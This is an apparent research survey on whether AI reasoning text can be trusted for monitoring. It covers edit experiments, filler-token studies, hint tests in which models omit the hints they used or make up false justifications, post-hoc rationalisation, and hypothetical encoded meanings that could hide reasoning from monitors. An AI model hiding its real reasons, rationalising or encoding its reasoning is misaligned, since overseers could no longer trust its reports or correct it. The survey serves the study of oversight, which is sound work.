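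### How a model responds to its own words

When a model writes "65", the token enters the next forward pass in the same way as a "65" in the user's question. The model should therefore tend to use sums in its own writing the way it learned to use them in other people's.

Levy and colleagues object that only the model needs to be able to decode its reasoning. They compare the model to a person solving a problem on a whiteboard who can add one word every ten seconds and then forgets everything. This person might write abbreviations or apparent gibberish that they will understand when they next look at the board, but that an onlooker could easily misinterpret.

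However, the person at the whiteboard knows who will read the notes and can plan a code for that reader. A model fresh from pretraining has had no practice at this, because in pretraining it only continues existing documents, never its own samples. As in the signalling game, it would also do worse if it changed only how it writes or only how it responds to what it has written. Levy and colleagues themselves hypothesise that elaborate codes might conflict with patterns in the training text or require extra computation, which would bias models towards ordinary meanings. This is most plausible immediately after pretraining, since reinforcement learning lets a model practise on its own text.

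### Whether later training could replace human usage

Brown-Cohen and colleagues believe reinforcement learning has so far shaped the chain of thought less than pretraining has, and that the text is therefore probably still interpretable. They warn that this may change if developers greatly expand reinforcement learning. Korbak and colleagues explain that the change matters because, before reasoning models, nearly all the training pressure came from data that people had written or rated.

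Some evidence suggests that reinforcement learning tends to keep a model close to its starting point. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared it with supervised fine-tuning at similar levels of performance on a new task, and found that it better preserved the model's earlier knowledge and abilities. Among the many ways to solve the task, reinforcement learning on a model's own attempts favoured those with the smallest KL divergence from the original model. KL divergence measures how much two probability distributions differ, here those over what each model would write. This finding makes sense because a model can't be rewarded for a phrasing it never produces.

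Two papers support the argument less directly. According to *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026), pretraining makes reasoning in natural language a strong local optimum, so small departures from it make the model worse. A model would probably need a lot of further optimisation to escape it and reason purely in vectors. But a model could keep writing English while changing what some phrases do, and that might take much less optimisation. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning doesn't update all of a network's parameters, even when it could. But updating a small part of the network might be enough to change how the model uses a phrase.

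On the other side, *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (Sullivan and Koller, 2026) proves that rewarding only correct answers sets no limit on how far reasoning can drift from human language, whereas supervised fine-tuning does set one because its examples come from a fixed source. This is compatible with the finding by Shenfeld and colleagues that supervised fine-tuning can take a model arbitrarily far from where it started. They measure distance from the original model, which can grow large if the examples are unlike anything that model would have written. Sullivan and Koller's proof covers every course of training in which the reward never falls, including courses that a real optimiser might never take.

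So even if the reward does nothing to preserve human usage, the model's starting point still does. How much it helps depends on the task, because even the closest solution could be far from the starting point if the model can't solve the task with anything like its original reasoning. Meaning can also change while the KL divergence stays small, because a new role for one rare phrase would hardly change the overall probabilities.

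The premise would be false if reinforcement learning made a phrase reliably affect the model's next steps in a way its English meaning didn't predict. Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose a more general test, replacing the reasoning with a paraphrase that means the same to people. If the model relies only on that meaning, it should perform as well as before. Unfamiliar wording can itself lower performance, so they describe a version by Fabien Roger of Anthropic that first lightly fine-tunes the model on both the original and the paraphrased reasoning.

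A model could pass this test and still use words differently from its readers. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, give the example of a model that secretly uses "good" to mean "bad". A paraphrase would preserve the reversed meaning. They doubt that training would happen to produce a sophisticated reinterpretation of all of English, but a reversal limited to a few words would be simpler.

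### Whether the work has to pass through the text

The argument for premise 4 draws on the theory of circuits, which are networks of simple operations. A circuit's depth is the length of its longest path from input to output, or how many operations must happen one after another. A forward pass can do a lot of work in parallel but has limited depth. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that, under widely believed conjectures, low-depth circuits can't solve some problems that ordinary computers can solve efficiently, including a standard form of planning under uncertainty. To solve a large enough problem of this kind, a model would have to write down intermediate results and continue from them. But the theory describes how the required depth grows with the size of the problem, so an overseer can't use it to determine how much planning a particular model can do in a single pass.

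A model that has to write down some of its reasoning can still leave some out. Levy and colleagues describe another version of their Catalan program, which calculates two numbers in each cycle and records only the second. Every numeral it writes has its usual meaning, but half of the results are missing. The reply is that a longer task forces the model to write more often, so a long plan should leave many traces. The most worrying steps could still be among those the model doesn't write down.

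The premise also depends on tokens being the only route from late layers back to early ones. Davies and Bearman write that no developer of a frontier model has confirmed using an architecture that reasons in vectors instead, although such designs could bring large gains in efficiency and capability. The premise would fail for a model whose specification showed vectors passing directly from the end of one cycle to the start of the next. A model that could complete long tasks of many dependent steps without writing any reasoning would also be evidence against it. Outsiders usually can't inspect the specifications, and Davies and Bearman propose giving qualified third parties access. If models did reason mainly in vectors, the words in the reasoning text might keep their human meanings while most of the important work happened in the vectors.

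### Steps rooted in natural language

Brown-Cohen and colleagues turn their argument into two criteria for deciding which steps in a computation people can interpret. Training should have aimed the step directly at imitating human text or at looking good to people, and it should have put little other pressure on the step. Pressure against human language is worse than pressure unrelated to it. They apply these criteria to six cases, in roughly decreasing order of interpretability:

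| Step in the computation | Main influence of training | Can people interpret it? |
|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought without reinforcement learning for task success | Human text and human approval | Yes |
| Drafts in a text diffusion model | Human text | Yes |
| Chain of thought in a reasoning model | Human text, then success at tasks | Probably, for now |
| Weighted mixtures of possible tokens | Same as for ordinary tokens | Yes, but possibly harder to use |
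| Vectors passed on in place of tokens | Varies | Probably not, if trained only for success at tasks |
| Ordinary activations | No direct aim at human language | Not without further tools |

Their second criterion requires a difficult judgment about how much reinforcement learning is too much. Sheffield and colleagues wanted a rule that developers could apply before training a model. They measure opaque serial depth, the longest chain of computation that passes through no interpretable step, so they have to define which steps are interpretable. They count any step that is "natural-language-rooted", meaning that it meets four conditions.

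The step must start out imitating human-understandable media, including code, images and audio as well as text. The developer must not expand its outputs beyond tokens that acquired their use through this imitation, except for a few with an assigned meaning, such as an end-of-text marker. This rules out "abstract" chains of thought, in which a model learns to reason with extra tokens that have no particular relation to human language. The developer also must not make the model treat the tokens as a different type of data, for example by adding together the vectors for several sampled tokens and feeding the sum back into the model.

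The remaining condition concerns backpropagation, which works backwards through a network to calculate how each weight should change. In ordinary training, this calculation never passes back through a sampled token, because sampling is a discrete choice and has no gradient. Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning start at the token and adjust the pass that produced it. If the calculation instead ran from a later pass back through the token, it could adjust the signal to suit the later layers in ways that correspond to nothing in human language. Sheffield and colleagues consider this more dangerous than reinforcement learning, which mostly searches among outputs derived from pretraining.

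Ordinary chain of thought meets all four conditions. When a standard model writes "check the total", the tokens come from a vocabulary it learned from human text, later passes read them as text, and nothing backpropagates through them. Sheffield and colleagues imagine a case that fails, in which a model converts its activations into long passages of text, then converts the text back into activations and continues from there. The developer has trained the converter to make the text as useful as possible for reconstructing the activations. The passages might look like reasonable English, but the model uses them as a code for its activations. If the reconstruction were nearly perfect, the developer could remove the text without affecting the computation.

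The conditions still leave room for disagreement about mixtures of tokens. Brown-Cohen and colleagues regard them as interpretable because they are still based on tokens and the model's training is unchanged. Sheffield and colleagues exclude them because a mixture is a new type of output that never acquired a meaning in pretraining.

Sheffield and colleagues also concede that a model's reasoning steps remain natural-language-rooted even if ordinary reinforcement learning gradually makes them illegible. The same is true after aggressive length penalties or direct training on the reasoning. Another model that learns from the garbled text can also qualify, because the definition counts the outputs of rooted steps as human-understandable media. So would a model that had come to use "check the total" as a signal to go on to the next item. Rootedness therefore shows that a convention came from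 human usage, but not that the model still follows that usage.

Sheffield and colleagues accept this limitation because nobody can know before training whether the text will stay legible. They also worry that requiring legibility would encourage developers to train the reasoning to look like clean English, which could make it less faithful. They decided against requiring that reasoning survive paraphrase because developers can't check this in advance either, but they recommend that developers measure it once a model exists.

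## Whether the model uses its words as readers do

A model could learn every word from people and still use some of them differently when it reasons. Researchers can test for this by altering the tokens in its reasoning and watching how the model continues. Levy and colleagues argue that reading the tokens isn't enough. They call the sequence "reasoning tokens" when they mean the input to the model's next cycle, and "reasoning text" when they mean the same sequence read as English. They view the tokens as stored state, which they call State over Tokens, and therefore warn that the text may be incomplete and that the model may not give it the meaning readers do. Even a sentence like "I need to reconsider this approach" might encode something unrelated to reconsidering.

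### What an edit can reveal

Levy and colleagues' programs for the Catalan numbers show how an edit can uncover a hidden code. After the first, each Catalan number is a sum of products of the earlier ones:

C(n) = C(0)C(n−1) + C(1)C(n−2) + … + C(n−1)C(0), with C(0) = 1

An ordinary program that has written 1, 1, 2, 5, 14 therefore calculates 1×14 + 1×5 + 2×2 + 5×1 + 14×1 = 42. The disguised program, which adds 10 to every number it writes and subtracts it again on reading, has written 11, 11, 12, 15, 24. It then writes 52 and reports 42.

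Suppose a researcher changes the 24 to 25 and lets the disguised program continue. The last number enters the sum twice, each time multiplied by the first number. The program's next number rises by only 2, from 52 to 54, because the program treats "11" as 1. If it treated "11" as eleven, the next number would rise by 2 × 11 = 22.

A reader who knew the formula could have become suspicious without running an experiment, since the numerals, taken at face value, would give 1,002 instead of 52. But overseers rarely have a formula that connects one sentence of a model's reasoning to the next.

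Reading can also fail when the numerals have their usual meaning. Three programs could all write 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42. One adds up products of earlier numbers, a second multiplies the previous number by a ratio (which happens to be 3 at this step), and the third takes each number from a stored table and ignores what it has written. If a researcher changes 14 to 15, the programs answer 44, 45 and 42 respectively. Their unedited texts are identical, so a reader couldn't tell the programs apart. People also find it hard to judge how later steps depend on earlier ones in real reasoning text. Levy and colleagues cite their own earlier study, in which readers failed to identify the causal relations in how a model had generated its text.

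### Numbers that carry through to the answer

Zhu, Wang and Sui (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables*, made similar edits to a language model's reasoning. They fine-tuned Qwen-2.5-1.5B, a small pretrained model, on worked solutions to long multiplication and to the problem of finding the path with the largest sum through a grid of numbers. They then replaced one intermediate number with a random one and compared the model's answer with the answer that the altered number should produce.

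In one case, the model used a written carry just as a person would while multiplying 8493 by 7. The first step is 7 × 3 = 21, so it wrote 1 and carried 2. The researchers changed the carry to 4. The next step then came to 63 + 4 = 67 instead of 65, and the model gave 59471 instead of 59451.

Other edits failed, more often in multiplication than in the grid problems. The most common cause was that the model took a shortcut. When multiplying by 1, for example, it copied the number instead of assembling the result from the digits it had just written. Changing a carry could then change the next digit but not the product. People take the same shortcut, so these failures don't suggest that the digits had an unusual meaning.

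The words around the numbers mattered much less. Zhu and colleagues removed words such as "carry" from the training examples, leaving only numbers and symbols, and a model fine-tuned on these examples did about as well. Their results are therefore evidence that the model and its readers give the numerals the same meaning, but they provide little evidence about verbal reasoning. The model also learned its procedure from worked examples, and a model that developed its own reasoning under reinforcement learning might behave differently.

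### Reasoning that belongs to another problem

Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, tested whether reasoning unrelated to a problem can still help a model solve it. They used mazes on a 30-by-30 grid and the standard search algorithm A*, which keeps a list of squares to explore. A* repeatedly picks the square with the lowest sum of distance from the start and estimated distance to the goal, then adds that square's neighbours to the list. A log of the search has a "create" entry for every square added to the list and a "close" entry for every square explored. Since each entry has an exact meaning, a program can check whether a log is valid.

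The researchers trained networks of about 380 million parameters from scratch on 500,000 mazes. Some networks learned from the solutions alone, and others from each maze's search log followed by its solution. For a third group, the researchers shuffled the logs so that each maze came with the log from a different maze. They also fine-tuned a pretrained model, Qwen3-8B, in the same three ways, using 50,000 mazes and logs written as English sentences. The table gives the percentage of test mazes that each version solved.

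| Test mazes | From scratch: solutions only | From scratch: correct logs | From scratch: swapped logs | Pretrained: solutions only | Pretrained: correct logs | Pretrained: swapped logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson (same type as in training) | 10.0 | 79.9 | 83.3 | 99.7 | 100.0 | 98.0 |
| Kruskal | 6.9 | 83.2 | 85.0 | 98.5 | 99.9 | 98.2 |
| Depth-first | 0.0 | 54.0 | 52.6 | 78.2 | 99.3 | 76.6 |
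| Drunkard's walk (cave-like) | 0.1 | 0.0 | 11.7 | 61.5 | 53.4 | 38.1 |
| Searchformer (cave-like) | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 6.0 | 0.7 |

Among the networks trained from scratch, those that learned from swapped logs did about as well as those that learned from correct ones. The swapped-log networks never wrote a valid log for the maze they were solving, yet they solved far more mazes of the familiar type than networks that wrote no log. The ordinary meaning of the log entries can't explain this benefit.

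The network might have used the extra tokens as room for computation, regardless of their content, so the entries didn't necessarily have a private meaning. Valmeekam and colleagues speculate that the log acts as an addition to the prompt that makes a correct answer more likely, and such an addition needn't be interpretable. They also found that swapping some of the logs lowered accuracy at first, but accuracy recovered as the proportion of swapped logs increased. They take this to mean that consistency matters more than correctness.

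Their other evidence comes from the networks trained on correct logs. On mazes of the training type, 97.7 per cent of the correct solutions came with a valid log. Valmeekam and colleagues argue that the figure would be 100 per cent if a valid log reliably predicted a correct solution. This is a demanding standard, because someone can make a mistake in their working and still reach the right answer. But in a separate experiment with a smaller training set, the figure fell to 51.8 per cent on mazes that needed longer searches than any in training.

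Reinforcement learning weakened the connection further in one case. A network that had learned from correct logs of cave-like mazes went from solving 56.2 to 89.1 per cent of them, but the proportion of its correct solutions with a valid log fell from 81.1 to 43.4 per cent. The network increasingly wrote "close" for squares that weren't on its list. Badly formatted entries don't explain the fall in valid logs, since they became rarer across the test mazes. Rewarding correct solutions evidently didn't preserve the meaning that earlier training had given "close".

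Valmeekam and colleagues conclude that relying on reasoning tokens for monitoring is unwise in safety-critical domains, and recommend checking the model's solutions independently instead. Kambhampati and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!*, say that recent appeals to keep reasoning monitorable reflect a growing realisation that the reasoning may have no interpretable meaning.

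The maze results only weakly support such a general conclusion. The networks were trained from scratch, not on human writing, so they had never learned the ordinary use of "close". They show that a model can benefit from reasoning text without using the text's ordinary meaning, but they don't show that models pretrained on human text usually do this.

The results for the pretrained model suggest the opposite. Training on swapped logs gave it a higher score than training on solutions alone on only one of the five maze types, by half a percentage point. Correct logs raised its score on depth-first mazes from 78.2 to 99.3 per cent. Training on solutions alone produced nearly all of the improvement that the model showed after training on swapped logs. Valmeekam and colleagues describe these results as largely consistent with the others because that improvement over the model before fine-tuning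 was large. The comparison is only suggestive, since the model may have seen similar mazes in pretraining, and correct logs lowered its score on one of the cave-like types.

### Cutting, rewording and replacing the reasoning

Researchers had already tried simpler edits on large pretrained models. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), Lanham and colleagues used four tests that later work has often repeated or criticised:

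- Cut the reasoning short and ask for an answer. If the answer is the same, the model may not have needed the rest.
- Insert a mistake and let the model continue. If the answer doesn't change, the model may not have relied on that step.
- Paraphrase the reasoning. If performance falls, the exact wording may have carried information that its ordinary meaning didn't.
- Replace the reasoning with filler, such as a row of dots. If the model does just as well, it may have benefited only from the extra computation.

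Each test supports only a limited conclusion. A model might reach its answer early and write the rest as a check. Cutting off the check would then change nothing, even if every word had its usual meaning. Recent work suggests that models often settle on an answer before their text reveals it. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda, 2026) cites a study by Boppana and colleagues in which the final answer could be decoded from a model's activations much earlier than a monitor could detect it in the text. The paraphrase test is limited because it can't detect a systematic reversal of meaning.

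The results for filler have changed the most. Lanham and colleagues found that replacing the reasoning with dots gave no benefit. Pfau and colleagues (2024) showed that small transformers could learn to use filler, but *Reading Between the Dots* (2026) notes that this took special training on tasks whose parts can be worked out in parallel. Newer models can use filler without such training. Redwood Research's *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens* (2025) reported that Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45 per cent of a set of fairly easy competition problems when it had to respond immediately, and 51 per cent when filler such as "1 2 3" came first.

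Baherwani and colleagues extended this to 13 models and 17 kinds of filler, including number sequences, animal names and repeated words. In each test, the same filler followed every question, so it carried no information about any particular answer. They gave each model ten solved examples in this format and told it to answer immediately. For most of the models, including Opus 4.5, they also inserted the filler and the start of the answer themselves, so the model could not write out any reasoning first. With the numbers from 1 to 100 as filler, Opus 4.5 improved from 71.8 to 81.8 per cent on four-digit multiplication and from 45.8 to 57.0 per cent on arithmetic with several operations.

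The largest gain, 30 points for Opus 4.6 on the arithmetic task, is less reliable. The researchers couldn't start that model's answers for it, and it often wrote out its reasoning despite instructions not to. They had to discard those responses, which may have left mostly the easier problems.

The choice of filler still mattered. Counting as filler did not help Qwen3-235B with multiplication, but every kind of filler helped it count the variables in a piece of code. With another Qwen model, lists of animals or fruits reduced accuracy on multiplication from 90.6 per cent to zero, apparently because the model stopped using the short answer format and produced long outputs. Filler can therefore also act as a cue about how to respond.

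It's also unclear how much of the benefit comes from extra work on the question. In one test without solved examples, Qwen3-235B solved 57.3 per cent of multiplication problems without filler and 60.9 per cent with it. When Baherwani and colleagues blocked the filler positions from receiving any information from the question, the score was still 60.7 per cent, so the model can't have been working on the problem at those positions.

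*Reading Between the Dots* gives better evidence of hidden work in two other models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2. It reports that information about the question passes through the filler positions before reaching the answer. When the researchers moved the stored vectors at those positions from one question to another, the models' answers swapped accordingly. So a model can be computing something quite different from the number written at a filler position.

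These findings support the warning about completeness more than the one about shared meaning. A model might use "check the total" in the ordinary way and also use the activations at those words for unrelated work. *Filler tokens don't allow sequential reasoning* describes an important limit on filler. Filler lets a model do more things in parallel but not take more steps in sequence, because a dot fixed in advance can't carry a result back to the first layer as a written "65" can.

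Baherwani and colleagues also acknowledge that fillers help much less than real reasoning does on the same problems. In *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?*, Wang and Reid (2026) likewise report evidence that the content of a chain of thought matters, not its length.

### When an edit changes the mechanism

Kang, Musker and colleagues (2026) found in *Schrödinger's CoT* that inserting a mistake into a model's reasoning can change how the model works. This complicates what seems the most direct way to find out whether a model uses what it has written. They studied GPT-OSS-20B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, on 256 additions of three-digit numbers. For 111 + 435, the reasoning reads "111 + 400 = 511, 511 + 30 = 541, 541 + 5 = 546". The researchers changed the second "511" to "611" and checked whether the model gave the next sum as 641, which follows from the edit, or 541.

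The model followed this edit in only 21.1 per cent of cases. The average over five steps of the reasoning was 39.3 per cent. But when the researchers changed both copies of "511" to "611", the model followed the edit every time. It seems to use the number when the copies agree. When they conflict, it usually seems to rely on something else, and Kang and colleagues think it works out the sum from the original question.

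They tested this explanation using the model's attention patterns, which determine how much each position draws on every earlier one. They recorded the patterns from unedited additions and forced the model to use them on the edited ones. The model then followed the edit in 73.3 per cent of cases. When the patterns came from other edited additions, it followed the edit in only 14.7 per cent, so forcing the model to use recorded patterns doesn't by itself explain the increase.

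The researchers also changed the activations directly, one layer at a time. The model mostly followed changes in layers 5 to 19, but not in earlier or later ones. This fits a process in which the early layers detect the inconsistency and attention then shifts away from the altered number. A change in the middle layers would come too late to be detected but early enough to affect the answer.

An edit that fails to change the answer is therefore poor evidence about what the model does when nobody has edited its reasoning. The continuations of the edited reasoning show a related problem with the test that Lanham and colleagues used. Kang and colleagues read 60 of them and sorted them into four types:

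| What the model did after the mistake | Share |
|---|---|
| Pointed out the mistake and corrected it | 73.3% |
| Carried the mistake through to a wrong answer | 3.3% |
| Added an unnecessary step that led back to the right answer | 10.0% |
| Reasoned with the mistake but gave the right answer anyway | 13.3% |

If a model corrects a mistake inserted into its reasoning, or carries the mistake through to its answer, that suggests it is using the text. Only carrying the mistake through changes the answer, though, and the error-insertion test counts an unchanged answer as a sign that the model didn't rely on its reasoning. Kang and colleagues add that even an explicit correction might be a rationalisation, if the model already had the right answer and made the correction to get back to it.

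Zhu and colleagues' results probably differ because their model needed its text more. That small model began to struggle with three-digit multiplication when it had to answer directly, so it had little besides the text to rely on after an edit. Kang and colleagues chose addition because GPT-OSS-20B might be able to do it without writing steps. They expect models to depend more on their reasoning for harder problems, but suspect that the same side effects will occur there, since each step is still easy.

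Their results are also some evidence that the model uses numbers as readers do, because a model that rejects "611" just after writing "511" is responding to a contradiction that a human reader would see too. To find out whether the model relies on a number, a researcher should change every copy of it, so that the edited text remains consistent. This is easy in a sum with a fixed layout, but in ordinary prose several differently worded sentences may support the same claim. If the researcher misses one, the model may rely on it instead of the edited sentence.

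## Whether the reasoning text reports what produced the answer

A model, like a person, can write good English and still leave out the real reason for a decision or be wrong about it. Suppose a prompt mentions in passing that the person who submitted an expense claim is a director. The model would normally ask for a missing receipt, but it approves the claim because of the claimant's rank.

The model might write, "The receipts add up to 65, so I approve." The sum may be right, but the sentence omits the claimant's rank. If the model had decided to approve before it wrote anything, its arguments would be a rationalisation. The model might also write something false, such as "Every receipt is here."

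All of these failures can happen without a change in what the words mean. "Every receipt is here" is false only if the words have their ordinary meaning, so an overseer who calls it false has already assumed that meaning. The overseer would have reason to suspect that the sentence meant the opposite only if the model regularly wrote it when a receipt was missing and then asked for the receipt. Rationalisation casts doubt on the meaning of fewer words, mainly "so" and "because" when the model applies them to its own decisions. An omission is no evidence about what the model's written words mean.

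Liu, Williams-King and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models*, similarly distinguish rationalisation from internalised reasoning and encoded reasoning. In internalised reasoning, a model works out the answer in its forward passes without expressing the work in its text. In encoded reasoning, the text carries information through a scheme other than its ordinary meaning. Of the three, only encoded reasoning changes what the text means. To produce a clear case of rationalisation, they put the correct answer in the prompt and trained a model to write out a full solution anyway. The solution could be sound and its words could have their ordinary meanings, but the model didn't need it to find the answer.

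### How a hint test works

Researchers rarely know what caused a model's answer, so in a hint test they supply a cause themselves. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, use a standard version:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint that points to a different answer, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is B."
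3. Keep only the cases in which the model switches to the hinted answer.
4. Count how many of these cases mention the hint in the reasoning.

Suppose a researcher does this with 100 questions, each with four possible answers. The model keeps its original answer on 60, switches to the hinted answer on 30, and to another answer on 10. If 12 of the chains of thought for those 30 mention the hint, the reveal rate is 12/30, or 40 per cent.

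Other studies count differently. *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), which tests commercial models on medical questions, reports what share of all explanations, including those where the model didn't follow the hint, mention it. If 18 of the other 70 chains of thought mention the professor, this rate is 30/100, or 30 per cent.

Some of the 30 switches might also have been unrelated to the hint. The model switched to one of the two remaining answers on 10 questions, about 5 for each answer, so perhaps 5 of the switches to the hinted answer were random too. If none of those 5 mentioned the hint, the reveal rate among the answers the hint changed would be 12/25, or 48 per cent.

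Someone also has to decide what counts as a mention. A model might bring up the professor only at the end, to compare answers, or might say that the suggestion persuaded it. Zaman and Srivastava had a language model make this judgment, and it agreed with their own labels 80 per cent of the time. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) cites earlier work in which three methods of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. For hints that appeal to a model's tendency to agree with people, two of the methods agreed barely more often than chance. Small differences between published rates therefore mean little.

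### What the tests have found

Turpin and colleagues introduced this approach in 2023, before current reasoning models existed. They gave models cues such as a pattern in the positions of the correct answers or a suggestion from a supposed expert. According to Young, these cues systematically influenced the models' answers, but the models' explanations never mentioned them.

In Anthropic's 2025 experiment, Chen and colleagues gave models six types of hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints it used 25 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek R1 did so 39 per cent of the time. Rewarding correct answers raised the rate of disclosure only modestly before it levelled off. According to Young, the chains of thought that left out the hint were longer than those that mentioned it, so an overseer shouldn't take length as a sign that a model has disclosed what influenced its answer.

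Chen and colleagues also rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that matched the hints. The models learned to follow the hints but mentioned them in fewer than 2 per cent of cases. Exame reports that the models often made up false justifications for the wrong answers instead. The words in these justifications must have kept something like their ordinary meaning, because a passage can defend a wrong answer only if its sentences seem to support it.

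Young repeated the test with 12 reasoning models whose weights are public, the newest from early 2026. The models mentioned hints at rates from 39.7 per cent for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's family and training method predicted its rate better than its size did. The rate also varied by type of hint, averaging only 35.5 per cent for one of the six types. The two studies used different methods to detect mentions, so the higher figures don't show that models have become more likely to mention hints since 2025.

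A keyword search found acknowledgments of the hint in about 87.5 per cent of the reasoning texts but only 28.6 per cent of the final answers. Young suggests that the models recognise the influence and suppress it in their answers. A simpler explanation is that final answers are short and leave out most of the reasoning. Either way, an overseer who reads only the answer will not usually learn about the hint.

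Models may acknowledge some influences more often than others. Young cites a study by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek R1 acknowledged 94.6 per cent of harmful hints in logic puzzles but fewer than 2 per cent of helpful ones. If this pattern holds generally, an average over both types of hint would understate how often the reasoning text mentions the influences that overseers worry about most.

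### Whether an omission makes the reasoning unfaithful

Zaman and Srivastava object that a text can be incomplete without being unfaithful. A model's computation is spread over many components, so any summary a few sentences long has to leave things out. The three small models they tested failed to mention the hint in at least 80 per cent of the cases where it changed the answer. They then used other tests to check whether the reasoning in those cases still mattered.

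In one test, researchers replaced the reasoning with three dots. The answer changed in more than 20 per cent of cases in many settings, and in up to 60 per cent for one model. In another test, they made the model unlearn individual steps of its reasoning and checked whether its answer changed. For Llama-3.2-3B, at least half of the chains of thought they could test this way contained a step that changed the answer when unlearned. So a model can leave the hint out of its reasoning and still rely on some of what it writes.

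They also generated many responses to each hinted question and estimated the chance that at least one response in k would mention the hint. If c of n responses mention it, the chance is

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. For the professor hint, this chance approached 90 per cent at k = 16 with one model, though it stayed below 50 per cent with the other two. Zaman and Srivastava take the rise as a sign that the models were leaving out the hint for brevity.

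But the measure rises with k if a model ever mentions the hint. A model that mentions it in one response out of ten will do so at least once in 16 responses about 81 per cent of the time. An overseer usually has only the one response that led to the action. Zaman and Srivastava reply that the measure barely rose when the hint was in the metadata or marked with black squares, which suggests that the models almost never mention those hints.

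Finally, they argue that a hint can affect the answer through the reasoning without appearing in it. For example, the professor's suggestion might lead a model to recall only facts that favour B, and then to choose B because of those facts. They used causal mediation analysis, which separates an effect that passes through an intermediate step from one that bypasses it, and found that part of the hint's influence passed through the text. When a hint works this way, the reasoning is a cause of the answer, so an overseer would be right to think that the facts mattered but still wouldn't know why the model had selected them.

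### When the answer comes before the reasoning

Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, examined activations to find out whether a model decides on its answer before it starts to write, which a hint test can't show. They tested five small models on four sets of yes-or-no questions, such as whether a statement about sports was plausible. For each set, they recorded the activations at the last token before the reasoning, then subtracted the average for questions the model went on to answer "no" from the average for those it answered "yes". They used the resulting direction as a probe, scoring new questions by how closely the activation pointed in that direction.

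They measured the probes by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen "yes" case scores higher than a randomly chosen "no" case. A useless probe scores 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1. The table compares the probes' AUC with how much reasoning raised the models' accuracy on average, in percentage points.

| Questions | Probe AUC, lowest to highest of five models | Average gain from reasoning |
|---|---|---|
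| Anachronisms | 0.988 to 1.000 | 1.2 |
| Social acceptability | 0.993 to 0.998 | −0.2 |
| Sports plausibility | 0.808 to 0.961 | 9.4 |
| Logical deduction | 0.688 to 0.878 | 9.7 |

The AUC was above 0.9 for 14 of the 20 combinations of model and task. The probes did worst on logical deduction, where the models apparently worked out more of the answer as they wrote. But reasoning helped nearly as much on the sports questions, where the probes did well, as it did on logical deduction, so predicting an answer beforehand doesn't show that the reasoning was useless.

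A probe can also pick up information that the model doesn't use. Cox and colleagues therefore added multiples of the probe's direction to the activations while the model wrote. This often reversed the answer, and more often than adding a random perpendicular vector of the same length did. The random vectors' reversal rates levelled off around 50 per cent, as one would expect if the vectors eventually reduced the model to guessing.

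The reversed answers came with different kinds of bad reasoning. In one example, the unaltered model correctly judged a sentence about Lionel Messi implausible. After the researchers pushed it towards "yes", it wrote that Messi was a basketball player and judged the sentence plausible. In other cases, the premises were true but the answer didn't follow from them. Cox and colleagues think these cases show that the answer can change without the reasoning text causing the change. However, they kept adding the vector while the model wrote its final answer, so they may have just pushed it towards the word "yes" at that point.

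The Messi example is evidence against a private meaning, because the false statement supports the new answer only if "basketball player" has its usual meaning. The researchers also replaced correct reasoning with reasoning that contained a mistake. On the anachronism questions, every model switched its answer more than half the time. The models had rarely needed their own reasoning for these questions, but they could still follow the inserted reasoning to the wrong answer. Reasoning text can therefore change an answer that a probe could find before the reasoning began.

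Results from small models may not carry over to models that reinforcement learning has trained to reason. In one such model, Cox and colleagues had some success in predicting the answer but little in changing it. Goodfire's *Reasoning Theater* summarises a study of two much larger reasoning models, DeepSeek R1 and GPT-OSS-120B, by Boppana and colleagues, some of them at Goodfire, an interpretability company. They estimated the model's eventual answer at many points in its reasoning by three methods:

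- A probe predicted it from the activations so far.
- The researchers interrupted the model and made it answer at once.
- Another language model read the text so far and guessed which answer the first model favoured.

On MMLU, largely a test of factual recall, the probe and the forced answer were often right from the beginning, well before the reader could tell the answer from the text. On GPQA-Diamond, which has harder science questions, all three methods started with low accuracy and improved together. The study calls reasoning "performative" when the probe and the forced answer do better than the reader. By this measure, models' reasoning about hard questions is mostly genuine, but much of what they write about easy ones is unnecessary.

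When the researchers stopped DeepSeek R1 as soon as the probe's confidence reached 95 per cent, the model generated 68 per cent fewer tokens on MMLU and kept 97 per cent of its original accuracy. On GPQA-Diamond it generated only 33 per cent fewer tokens, with no loss of accuracy.

But a model with a likely answer may still be checking it. Text that examines each option before naming a favourite then reveals the answer late, but it isn't false. The text is misleading if the model writes that it has no idea which option is right when the probe's prediction is already confident and correct.

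The study also found that words like "Wait" and "Aha!" appeared twice as often in responses where the probe was unsure as in responses where it was confident, so the model uses them roughly as a reader would expect. But a single "Wait" did not reliably coincide with a change in the probe's prediction, so an overseer can't infer from it that the model changed its mind at that point.

Liu and colleagues propose a cheaper check that needs no probe. They compare p, the probability of a model's answer after its reasoning, with q, the probability of the same answer when it must respond immediately:

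(log p − log q) / −(log p + log q)

If the probability is 0.9 with reasoning and 0.1 without, the score is 0.91. If it's 0.9 in both cases, the score is 0. A score near zero means the model could have given the answer without reasoning, though it may still have used the reasoning on this occasion.

### Whether the text is informative enough

Barez and colleagues (2025) explained in a survey why a model's chain of thought does not fully show how the model reasons. They still considered it useful for monitoring, according to Zaman and Srivastava, but called for further checks, including causal tests based on the model's internal workings.

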